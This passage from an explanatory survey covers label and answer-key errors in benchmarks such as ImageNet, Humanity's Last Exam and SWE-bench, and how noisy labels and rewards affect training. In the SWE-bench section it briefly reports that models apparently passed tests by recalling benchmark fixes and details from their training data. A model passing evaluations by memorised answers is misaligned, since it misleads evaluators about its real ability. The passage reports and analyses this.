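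Volkov and colleagues' counts allow a rough breakdown of GPT-5.4's gain. Under the new labels, it was correct on about 2,450 more images than before. About 1,830 of the images it got right under the new labels had a wrong original label, so those images explain at most 1,830 of the gain. The other 620, a quarter of the total, must come from images whose original label was valid but where GPT-5.4 had given another acceptable answer. The true share is higher if GPT-5.4 had also been earning points by matching wrong labels.

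The same counts imply that EVA-02 had earned points for repeating the wrong label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 images that were mislabeled but did show some ImageNet class, or about a third. With 1,000 classes to choose from, independent errors would almost never coincide that often. The new labels removed those points but added about 1,400 for correct answers on the same group of images, so the total barely changed. EVA-02's training labels came from much the same procedure as the test labels, so it probably learned the procedure's mistakes. The model may also have been right about some of these images and the seven annotators wrong.

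Volkov and colleagues tested ten models. The top two and the bottom three kept their places under the new labels, while the five in between changed order. DINOv3 dropped from fifth to seventh.

They also restored the old rule of one right answer by cropping the images into 38,628 pictures that each contain exactly one labelled object. EVA-02 scored 77.8% on these, down from 91.4% on whole images, and fell behind SigLIP2-g, which scored 78.9%. But the crops also remove some surroundings and show objects that are small in the original images, so the drop doesn't measure how much accepting several answers had raised the score.

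### Tests built from what models get wrong

When leading models approach a perfect score, benchmark makers often build a harder test from the examples that models still fail. But a correct answer also counts as a failure when the label is wrong, so the harder test can collect label errors.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect by running such selections on ImageNet's validation images and looking up the selected images in ReImageNet. Of all the images with a definite verdict, 11.1% had a wrong label, compared with 61% of those that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong.

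A short formula connects the two numbers:

θ = πc / f.

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f is the share of images that survive the selection, c is the share of wrongly labelled images that survive, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the survivors. Out of N images, πN have wrong labels and πcN of those survive, so dividing by the fN survivors gives θ = πc/f. The selection concentrates errors whenever wrongly labelled images survive more often than images in general (c > f).

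When all 66 classifiers had to fail on an image for it to enter the "hard" set, 3.8% of images were selected. Wrong labels made up 11.1% of all labels but 61% of those in the hard set, so about 21% of the mislabelled images were selected, compared with about 1.7% of the correctly labelled ones. A wrong label therefore made an image roughly 12 times as likely to be selected. Under a milder rule, where only one classifier, a ResNet-50, has to fail, a quarter of the images are selected and 28% of them have wrong labels. Each time the share of images selected halves, the share of wrong labels among them rises by a factor of about 1.4.

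Many of the other survivors are also unsuitable for a benchmark, because they show several labelled objects and the models may have named a different one. Only 11% of the survivors are correctly labelled pictures of a single object that none of the 66 models could name.

Published benchmarks built from images that models misclassified differ in how many of their labels are wrong. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that the model CLIP could not classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. About half of them come from ImageNet's validation set, and 32% of that half have no correct label among the answers that ImageNet-Hard accepts. ImageNet-A seems to have far fewer label errors. One annotator, who saw no model's answers, found wrong labels on 10% of a sample, no higher than the rate in ImageNet as a whole. ImageNet-A's makers had people pick out clear pictures of single objects after the models had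 failed. They also let the models choose among only 200 classes, and Guo found that this restriction leaves fewer images that models fail on and concentrates label errors among them less.

That result also bears on an estimate by Volkov and colleagues in the ReImageNet paper that label errors are 1.7 to 5.8 times as common in benchmarks derived from ImageNet as in ImageNet itself. They counted how often two strong models agreed on an answer that contradicted the label. The highest multiple, for ImageNet-A, is probably too high, since its images were chosen to fool models and two models might well agree on a wrong answer.

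Guo rescored ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet images in two ways. Lenient scoring keeps the original answers and adds the classes that ReImageNet's annotators found in the picture. This raised the best model's score by 8.0 points, from 62.5% to 70.5%. Strict scoring accepts only classes that are in the picture and drops pictures that contain none. This raised the same model's score by 1.0 point, from 64.3% to 65.3%, and the 95% confidence interval for that gain includes zero.

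Lenient scoring can only raise a score, because a model that names something absent from the picture still gets the point if the old label made the same mistake. Strict scoring removes those points. It turned 26% of the model's errors into successes and 13% of its successes into errors. The model had more successes than errors to begin with, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. Anyone who reports a large gain from correction should therefore also report which answers are no longer accepted.

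Rankings changed less than the composition of the scores. Under strict scoring, the old and new orders had a Kendall's τ of 0.93, so only about 3 or 4% of model pairs swapped places. Models in the top ten moved by up to two places. A conclusion about image–text models was less stable. With the original labels, these models scored 3.7 points lower on ImageNet-Hard than their ordinary ImageNet accuracy would predict. With corrected labels for the whole benchmark, they scored 2.1 points higher than predicted. But AI judges made half of those corrections, and on the half that people had relabelled, the models still scored lower than predicted.

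Some images are hard even when their labels are correct. Guo took 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 in which the labelled class is the only one present, according to both ReaL and ReImageNet. A separate group of 36 models scored 44% on those, compared with 22% on the full 5,735.

### Exam questions for language models

Answer keys for language models also contain errors. MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, was for years the standard measure of their knowledge. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had experts recheck a sample of its questions and published the result as MMLU-Redux. They estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, and they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked.

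Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) replaced MMLU as a difficult benchmark, with 2,500 questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Guo lists it among the benchmarks whose questions were selected because current models failed them, so it may have collected wrong answer keys in the same way as ImageNet-Hard. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked every question. Outside experts judged the problem and the answer, several models attempted each question eight times, and a panel of in-house experts made the decision. The panel passed 668 questions unchanged. Two teams then independently proposed repairs for the faulty ones, and the panel approved 1,143 revisions. It could not settle the remaining 689, more than a quarter of the exam.

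Some of the 1,143 revisions fixed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. The last two columns of the table cover only the questions whose wording or answer changed. All the models date from late 2025 or early 2026, and newer ones have overtaken them.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
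| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Every model gained between 8 and 12 points on the whole exam, and their order stayed the same. The gaps between them mostly shrank, although the formula for independent errors predicts that they should grow. DeepSeek-V3.2 was 5.1 points behind Qwen3-Max on the original exam and 1.8 behind on the revised one. On the changed questions, the models with high overall scores had matched the original answer more often, so they had less to gain. Not all of those matches were wrong answers that happened to agree with a wrong label, since a repair could change a question's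 wording without changing its answer.

The corrected questions were also easier than the rest. Grok 4.1 answered 43% of them correctly, compared with 29% of the whole exam. One possible explanation is that the reviewers used the models' attempts as evidence, so they were more likely to notice a faulty question if models could solve it and kept disagreeing with the key. Another is that some repairs moved the key towards the answers that models tend to give, which would make part of the gain circular. The panel made the final decisions, and it is hard to tell from the scores how much the models influenced it. Many of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained no more than its rivals.

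One revised question shows how much judgement goes into a correction. It was about speculative decoding, in which a "draft" model proposes text and a "target" model accepts or rejects it, and it asked for the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips introduce tiny rounding differences. The revised answer is exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer who has seen those rounding differences might prefer the original answer.

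Correcting the key also changed how overconfident the models looked. On HLE, models give a confidence rating with each answer, and their calibration error is high when their confidence doesn't match how often they are right. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the changed questions fell from 63 to 28. Much of its apparent overconfidence on those questions came from confident answers that were marked wrong because the question or key was faulty.

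In early 2025 the best score on the full exam was 8%, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025). By August 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 55.5% on the 2,158 text-only questions, according to *All evaluations*, a results page from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools. Errors in the answer key clearly do not explain a rise of that size, but they may limit further gains. In the table, most models' gain on the whole exam was about 26% of their gain on the changed questions, so the changed questions must make up about 26% of the exam. A model that answered every other question correctly and never matched a faulty answer would score 74% on the original key. The real ceiling is somewhat higher because models do match some of the faulty answers,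 but further gains on the original key could come partly from reproducing its errors.

HLE's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since released a refined version called HLE-Diamond, with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies that models answer them without tools. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond. Comparing this score with the 55.5% on the original HLE would not isolate the effect of better answer keys, because the model and the mix of questions also changed.

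New questions written by experts can also contain errors. FrontierMath is a set of research-level mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In June 2026 its maintainers corrected 135 of its 350 problems and removed another 12, 42% in total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

### Programming tests that reject working code

The automated tests that serve as labels in programming benchmarks can fail good code or pass bad code. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the code from before the repair, and must write a fix that passes the hidden tests that came with the original human fix.

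Those tests were written to check one particular fix, so they sometimes reject other fixes that work. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three engineers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. That set became a standard measure of progress, and by February 2026 the best score was 80.9%.

OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the tests called a function named "get_annotation", which was not mentioned in the bug report, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another, the tests covered three separate bugs but the description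 covered only one.

OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model had failed, the same kind of selection that Guo studied, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the 500, and there may be others among the problems that nobody audited. Three independent reviewers per problem had missed all 82 in 2024. Faults like these are hard to notice until models solve most of the sound problems, because before then most failures have ordinary causes.

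The highest possible score would be 83.6% if no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added a parameter of that name. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three reproduced details of some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, which they had apparently seen in training. Passing a sound problem is at least some evidence of skill, but a model that passes tests requiring an unstated name is more likely to have remembered it.

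OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. In eight months the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of that benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents ran the tests and read the surrounding code for each one, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

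The best model scored 80.3%, which is higher than the share of sound tasks, so it must have passed some of the broken ones. By the agents' count it passed at least 56 of them, and by the engineers' count at least 105. Some tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers saw this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Repairing those tests would lower scores, while repairing the overly strict ones would raise them. The number of broken tasks isn't enough to tell which effect would be larger.

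### What to make of a corrected score

The evidence so far suggests that correcting test labels often has little effect on which of several models ranks best. The order stayed the same on HLE and nearly the same on ImageNet-Hard, although models with similar scores did change places. Correction matters more for estimating how often a model will be wrong. GPT-5.4 has an error rate of 27.5% on the original ImageNet labels and 22.4% on the new ones, though the lower figure depends on the decision to accept several answers.

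The effect on scores also depends on the annotators. ReaL and ReImageNet disagree about whether the original label is right for 14% of ImageNet's images. That is more than the error rate either project would need to find to explain most models' remaining mistakes. Guo put the share of wrong labels at 11.1% based on ReImageNet's annotations and 15.7% based on ReaL's. ReImageNet's annotators all have a European background, saw model predictions as they worked, and relied on online sources to identify unfamiliar animals. If they defined a class wrongly, the mistake affects every picture of that class.

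Volkov and colleagues warn that a cleaner benchmark "may produce unwarranted confidence in evaluation results". Their project changed the labels but kept the pictures, which date from 2012 and may no longer resemble the images a model will be used on. For example, a picture correctly labelled "cellular telephone" still shows a phone from 2012 or earlier.

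## How much do wrong labels harm the model trained on them?

Wrong training labels can distort a model's probabilities without changing its decisions. In the earlier example of random flips, the model learned a melanoma risk of 14% where the true risk was 10%. If it only has to choose between "melanoma" and "mole", it answers "mole" in both cases. The errors change the decision only when they move the learned probability across the threshold between the two answers.

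### How errors move the decision threshold

Let p be the true probability that an example with a given appearance is positive, such as a melanoma. Suppose labellers record a share a of true positives as negative and a share b of true negatives as positive. The probability of a positive label is then

(1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = b + Jp,

where J = 1 − a − b is the labellers' Youden's index. A model that fits the labels perfectly learns b + Jp and answers "positive" when this exceeds 50%. As long as J is positive, that happens when

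p > (0.5 − b) / J.

If the two error rates are equal, J is 1 − 2b and the right-hand side is 0.5. The wrong labels then pull every probability towards 50% but never past it, so the model gives the same answers as one trained on correct labels.

Unequal flip rates move the threshold. If labellers record 40% of true positives as negative and get every negative right, J is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%. A lesion with a 75% chance of being a melanoma then has only a 45% chance of being labelled as one, so the model classifies it as a mole and is wrong for three out of four such lesions. The imaginary pathologist who misses 10% of melanomas and mistakes 3% of moles for melanomas moves the threshold only to 54%. The loss in accuracy depends on how many examples lie between the old threshold and the new one, so even a threshold of 83% changes few answers if nearly every lesion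 is clearly a melanoma or clearly a mole.

Mislabelling positives and negatives at the same rate is harmless only when the decision threshold is 50%. A clinic might refer patients to a specialist whenever the model estimates their risk at above 10%. If 5% of labels are flipped each way, a patient with a true risk of 5.6% gets an estimate of 10%, so the clinic also refers patients whose true risk is between 5.6% and 10%. At this threshold, the errors cancel only if labellers mislabel positives at nine times the rate they mislabel negatives.

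Suppose each label in a dataset with K classes flips with probability ε to one of the other classes, chosen at random. The true class remains the most common label as long as ε is below (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. With ten classes and 80% noise, for example, an unmistakable picture of a dog still gets the label "dog" 20% of the time and each other label about 9% of the time. Priebe, Huang and colleagues proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) that, at any noise level below this limit, certain networks approach the best possible rule as data grows, without special precautions.

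### Memorised errors and outvoted ones

The amount of data matters because a network can also memorise its examples. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues showed that image classifiers could fit a training set perfectly even when its labels were random. Random labels contain no rule to learn, so the networks must have memorised the examples individually. A network that memorises ordinary data memorises the wrong labels too.

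Yet networks often do well on very noisy data. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added randomly labelled images to a fixed set of correctly labelled ones, trained networks on the mixture, and tested them on clean data. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network still recognised more than 90% of the handwritten digits in MNIST. With ten, a larger network classified about 85% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

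Counting the labels makes the MNIST result less surprising. For each true label there are 100 random ones, and about ten of those are right by chance. So about 11 of every 101 labels are correct, while each of the nine wrong digits gets about ten. That makes 89% of the labels wrong, just under the 90% limit at which all ten digits would be equally common. When Rolnick and colleagues skewed the errors until one wrong digit was as common as the right one, performance broke down.

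This tolerance also requires a lot of data. With ten random labels per correct one, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy. With 50, it needed 10,000 correct labels among 510,000 in all. In an ordinary dataset, each wrong label also replaces a correct one, and the researchers found that losing correct examples did more harm than adding wrong ones.

The errors in these experiments never depended on the individual picture. To study the errors that people make, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid online workers to label the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, three workers to a picture, and compared the results with the official labels. They then created artificial errors that matched the human ones class by class. If the workers had called a certain share of trucks "automobile", the same share of trucks, picked at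 random, got that label in the artificial set. The table shows how a standard network trained on each set of labels scored on a clean test set.

| Training labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy, artificial errors | Accuracy, human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official labels | none | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Majority vote of three workers | 9.0% | 92.1% | 87.8% |
| One worker per picture | 17.2% | 91.0% | 85.0% |
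| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 86.7% | 77.7% |

The dataset in the last row is deliberately bad, but a careful project might well use the majority vote. With majority-vote labels, human errors lowered accuracy by five points, compared with less than one point for artificial errors.

People tend to mislabel pictures that are ambiguous or that resemble another class, so their errors cluster. Suppose 10% of the labels in a two-class dataset are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, the best decision rule stays the same. If they all fall on one-sixth of the pictures, 60% of the labels there are wrong, and a model that always predicts the more likely label gets that whole sixth wrong. Its error rate is then nearly 17%, compared with 10% for the labels it was trained on. Clustered errors are also easier to memorise. Networks usually learn the correctly labelled examples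 first and the errors later, and Wei and colleagues found that their network memorised human errors more readily than artificial ones.

The gap between human and artificial errors varies. On CIFAR-100, human errors lowered the score of standard training by only 1.2 points more than artificial ones did. The harm also depends on the training method. DivideMix, which treats pictures with suspicious labels as unlabeled, scored 92.6% on the worst set of human labels, 15 points above standard training. However, it failed on some of the degraded inputs in the experiments by Islam and colleagues.

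### Rewards from an unreliable checker

Developers of language models often train them on a different kind of label. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times, and a program compares each final answer with an answer key, or runs tests if the answer is code. An attempt that passes gets a reward of 1 and any other gets 0, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The answer key serves as the label, but the model learns from it only through its own attempts.

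Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm for this, scores each attempt at a problem by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass, those two score about +1.7 each and the other six about −0.6 each. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

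Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens if the checker is unreliable. In their noise model, the checker rejects a right answer with one fixed probability and accepts a wrong answer with another, and chance decides afresh at every attempt. J is then the probability that a right answer earns the reward minus the probability that a wrong one does. Let p now stand for the model's probability of answering a problem wrongly. In the simplest case,

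rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η sets the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is below zero, right answers die out. Noise that leaves J positive slows the improvement, but the model ends up in the same place.

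Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as long when J is 0.5. Their equation gives about the same figure for reducing p from 50% to 25% with a checker that misjudges 25% of right answers and 25% of wrong answers, compared with a perfect checker. But reducing p from 50% to 1% takes about five times as long, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 14 times as long. The delay grows because a rare wrong answer, which a perfect checker would separate from the rest of its group, is hard to distinguish from the right answers that an unreliable checker fails by mistake. So even if noise affects only the speed of training, the delay can be large for a model that has to be very reliable.

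To test the theory, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems, flipping the test results at random. Before training, the model solved about 13% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
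| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matched the sign of J, and even a J slightly below zero ruined the model. The claim that noisy training eventually reaches the same result is still a prediction, because the runs stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy ones were still behind.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ because accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones. One possible reason is that the equation divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. While most attempts are still wrong, a checker that never accepts a wrong answer gives out few rewards, so the standard deviation is small and each reward gets more weight.

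### When the answer key itself is wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, were much more pessimistic about the harm from wrong labels. They started from a surprising result by Shao and colleagues, who had trained a model for solving math problems entirely on answers that a model had produced and a program had marked as incorrect. On a standard set of problems, the trained model came within 5% of one trained on right answers.

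Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of these answers and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key. In other cases the checking program had not recognised a correct answer written in a different format. They had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to every problem, used a program and a second language model to check the recorded answers against those lists, and inspected samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems whose recorded answers were wrong.

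Training on these lowered accuracy by 8–10% compared with training on correct answers. The resulting model did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box, so it had probably learned little beyond the format. The loss grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5% when 10% were wrong to 9.8% when all were wrong.

The researchers also tried five algorithms that other teams had proposed as improvements on GRPO, including one that adjusts the rewards for known error rates. When half the answers were wrong, all five remained 3.1–7.3% behind ordinary GRPO trained on correct data.

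The wrong answers had come from the same base model, so it could easily produce them again. The model earned 149% more reward on the wrong answer key than on the correct one, and its answers became less varied. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than before training.

Ordinary human errors also did harm. BIRD is a dataset of questions paired with SQL queries, the commands that retrieve the answers from a database. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 of its training examples by hand and corrected the queries in 372 (62%), with a second person checking each correction. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7–12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. The researchers used a corrected version of the test set, because about a third of its examples had also contained errors. This is probably the study's most useful result for anyone deciding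 whether to pay for relabelling, because the errors were not introduced deliberately. BIRD's error rate is unusually high, though, and a cleaner dataset would have less to gain.

### How far the two studies agree

Much of the conflict comes from different assumptions about the noise. Rad and colleagues model the checker's mistakes as independent. A wrong answer may earn a reward on one attempt and nothing on the next, but over many attempts right answers earn more. A wrong answer key causes the same mistake every time, so more attempts cannot average it out.

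Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12 but the answer key has 15. The model answers 12 in 50% of its attempts, 15 in 30% and something else in 20%. No right answer earns the reward, but 60% of the wrong ones do, so J is −0.6 for this problem, and the equation predicts that the model will stop answering 12. When the data is entirely wrong, J is zero or negative for every problem, so the poor results on such data are consistent with the theory.

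A dataset with half its keys wrong is harder to interpret. Suppose the model answers in the same proportions on every problem. J is then 1 on the problems with correct keys, where training improves the answers, and −0.6 on the rest, where training makes them worse. Over the whole dataset, 50% of right answers and 30% of wrong answers earn a reward, which gives a J of 0.2. This average is misleading, because a J of 0.2 on every problem would only slow training. How the model does on new problems depends on how much it carries over from one problem to another, which the equation leaves out because it treats each problem separately.

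Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on that in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 800 mathematics problems with two kinds of wrong key. "Inactive" keys are answers the model practically never gives, so no attempt earns a reward and J is zero. "Active" keys are wrong answers the model does give, which makes J negative. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests, on which the model averaged 24.8% before training.

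| Share of wrong keys | Inactive keys | Active keys |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

With 90% of the keys wrong, inactive keys wasted most of the data, but the model still learned from the 80 correctly keyed problems. Active keys made it worse than before training. With up to 70% wrong, even active keys left the model well above its starting point. Early in training, accuracy on the wrongly keyed problems rose along with accuracy on the rest, apparently because skills learned on the correctly keyed problems carried over, but later it fell behind. The scores are somewhat uneven (inactive keys did slightly less harm at 70% than at 50%), so small differences in the table are not very informative.

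Yang and colleagues used the early improvement to repair keys during training. Their method replaces a key with the model's most frequent answer if that answer is becoming more frequent and has usually been the most frequent so far. With half the keys wrong, this raised the average score from 36.1% to 44.9% for inactive keys and from 35.5% to 41.9% for active ones. It helped much less when 90% of the keys were active errors, raising the score only to 25.1%.

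The damage also depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some correct answer keys with each model's own most common wrong answer. In most settings, results with up to 30% of keys wrong stayed close to those with correct keys. Qwen models still improved with training in mathematics and science when as many as 70% of keys were wrong, whereas Llama models got worse when 50% or more were wrong. In mathematics, a Llama model's reward rose almost as quickly with wrong keys as with right ones, which suggests that it was memorising answers. A small Llama model could improve even with 70% of keys wrong when it was trained further on mathematical text and worked solutions before the reinforcement learning.

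Zhu and Kang, who also used a Qwen model for their mathematical experiments, found no safe level of error. They disagree with Rahman and colleagues partly because they use a different comparison. Rahman and colleagues say that a model tolerates 70% noise if training still improves it, while Zhu and Kang measure how far it falls short of a model trained on correct answers, which it can do even after improving a good deal. Zhu and Kang also found a loss of 1.5% with 10% of the answers wrong, which others might call close to the result from clean data.

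The different noise assumptions therefore explain why a positive J across a whole dataset does not guarantee success. Whether independent mistakes leave a model's final ability intact remains unsettled, because the experiments by Rad and colleagues were too short to show it. Assuming independent mistakes may be reasonable for a language-model judge whose verdict on the same answer varies between runs. Zhu and Kang's assumption is more realistic for a fixed answer key or a fixed set of tests.

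### Cleaning data about preferences

Many qualities people want from a language model, such as a helpful tone, can't be checked against a correct answer, so developers collect preference data. Each example has a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the better one. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 automatic methods for cleaning such data.

The methods fall into three families:

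- A language model, GPT-4o, scores both responses, and the label counts as unreliable if the rejected response scores higher.
- Reward models do the scoring. In one version, researchers train them on the dataset itself and flag the examples where the preferred response has the smallest lead. In another, six publicly available reward models vote, and an example is suspect if all of them, or more than half, favour the rejected response.
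- Simple rules select examples by other features, such as how complex or varied the prompts are, or how much the prompt helps a model predict the response.

Most methods came in two versions, one that removes the suspect examples and one that flips their labels. Yeh and Li applied each method to four datasets, trained Llama3-8B on the resulting data, and had a separate reward model score its responses. The table gives the average scores for some of the methods. Higher is better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

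| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Keep the most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

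Removing data whose labels conflicted with the outputs of a majority of the reward models was the only one of the 13 methods that raised the score on all four datasets. It raised the score in 30 of 32 cases when tested with eight training algorithms on the four datasets, and in 15 of 20 cases when tested with five base models.

Flipping labels usually backfired. Five of the methods for finding suspect labels were tested with both removal and flipping, giving 20 comparisons with the uncleaned data for each. Removal raised the score in 13 comparisons and flipping in three. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the disputed examples from HelpSteer2, they found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Neither response to such a prompt is much good, so reversing the label does not help. Some of the disputed labels were correct,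 so flipping them introduced errors.

The scores may overstate the benefit of the winning method, because the reward model that produced them is likely to favour some of the same responses as the six others. GPT-4o, used as a separate judge, rated responses from the model trained on majority-cleaned data at least as good as those from the model trained on uncleaned data in 65–77% of comparisons. That supports the result, although ties count in the method's favour. Yeh and Li had no correct labels for comparison, so they could not measure how many of the removed examples were mislabelled. Some may have recorded genuine preferences that did not match most of the reward models' scores.

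## Can known error rates be allowed for without relabelling?

Developers who know how often labellers make each kind of mistake can correct for the average effect arithmetically. In the earlier example, 5% of the labels in each class are wrong, and the model learns a melanoma risk of 14% for certain lesions. The learned risk is b + Jp, where b is the share of true negatives recorded as positive (0.05), J is Youden's index (0.9) and p is the true risk. Solving for p gives (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.9, or 10%. Developers can do this without re-examining any slides, but they still won't know which labels are wrong.

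### The noise transition matrix

Researchers call the table of error rates for each true class a noise transition matrix, T. A pathologist who catches 80% of melanomas and mistakes 5% of moles for melanoma has this matrix:

| True class | Recorded as melanoma | Recorded as mole |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Mole | 0.05 | 0.95 |

J is 0.75 here. One matrix is enough only if the noise is class-dependent.

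### A loss that is right on average

A learning algorithm adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the recorded label, so a wrong label produces a wrong penalty. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) shows how to choose new penalties so that the effects of labelling errors cancel out on average.

Let ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ be the ordinary penalties for a positive and a negative label, L₊ and L₋ the corrected ones, and a the share of true positives recorded as negative. The average corrected penalty should equal the penalty for the true label:

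(1 − a)L₊ + aL₋ = ℓ₊ if the example is truly positive,

bL₊ + (1 − b)L₋ = ℓ₋ if it is truly negative.

Solving the two equations gives

L₊ = [(1 − b)ℓ₊ − aℓ₋] / J and L₋ = [(1 − a)ℓ₋ − bℓ₊] / J.

Suppose a model gives a lesion an 80% chance of being a melanoma. With the usual logarithmic loss, ℓ₊ is −ln 0.8, or 0.22, and ℓ₋ is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. For the pathologist above, L₊ is −0.15 and L₋ is 1.70. If the lesion is a melanoma, the average penalty is 0.8 × (−0.15) + 0.2 × 1.70 = 0.22, which matches ℓ₊. If it is a mole, the average penalty is 0.05 × (−0.15) + 0.95 × 1.70 = 1.61, which matches ℓ₋.

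The correction increases variance. The gap between the two corrected penalties is (ℓ₋ − ℓ₊) / J, so a wrong label shifts the corrected loss by 1/J times as much as it shifts the ordinary loss. The variance from random mislabelling therefore grows by a factor of 1/J², which is about 1.8 for this pathologist but 100 for a labeller with a J of 0.1. The errors still average out, but only over a much larger dataset.

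A simpler correction is enough if the model only has to choose between two answers. Unequal error rates move the decision threshold, as the previous section showed, so developers can move it back. In this pathologist's labels, a true melanoma risk of 50% appears as 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 42.5%, so the model should answer "melanoma" when its estimate is above 42.5%. Natarajan and colleagues also describe an equivalent method that gives mistakes on the two recorded classes different weights during training.

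### Backward and forward correction

In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), Patrini, Rozza and colleagues extended the idea to any number of classes. Their "backward" correction multiplies the list of penalties by the inverse of T. For two classes, this gives the formulas above.

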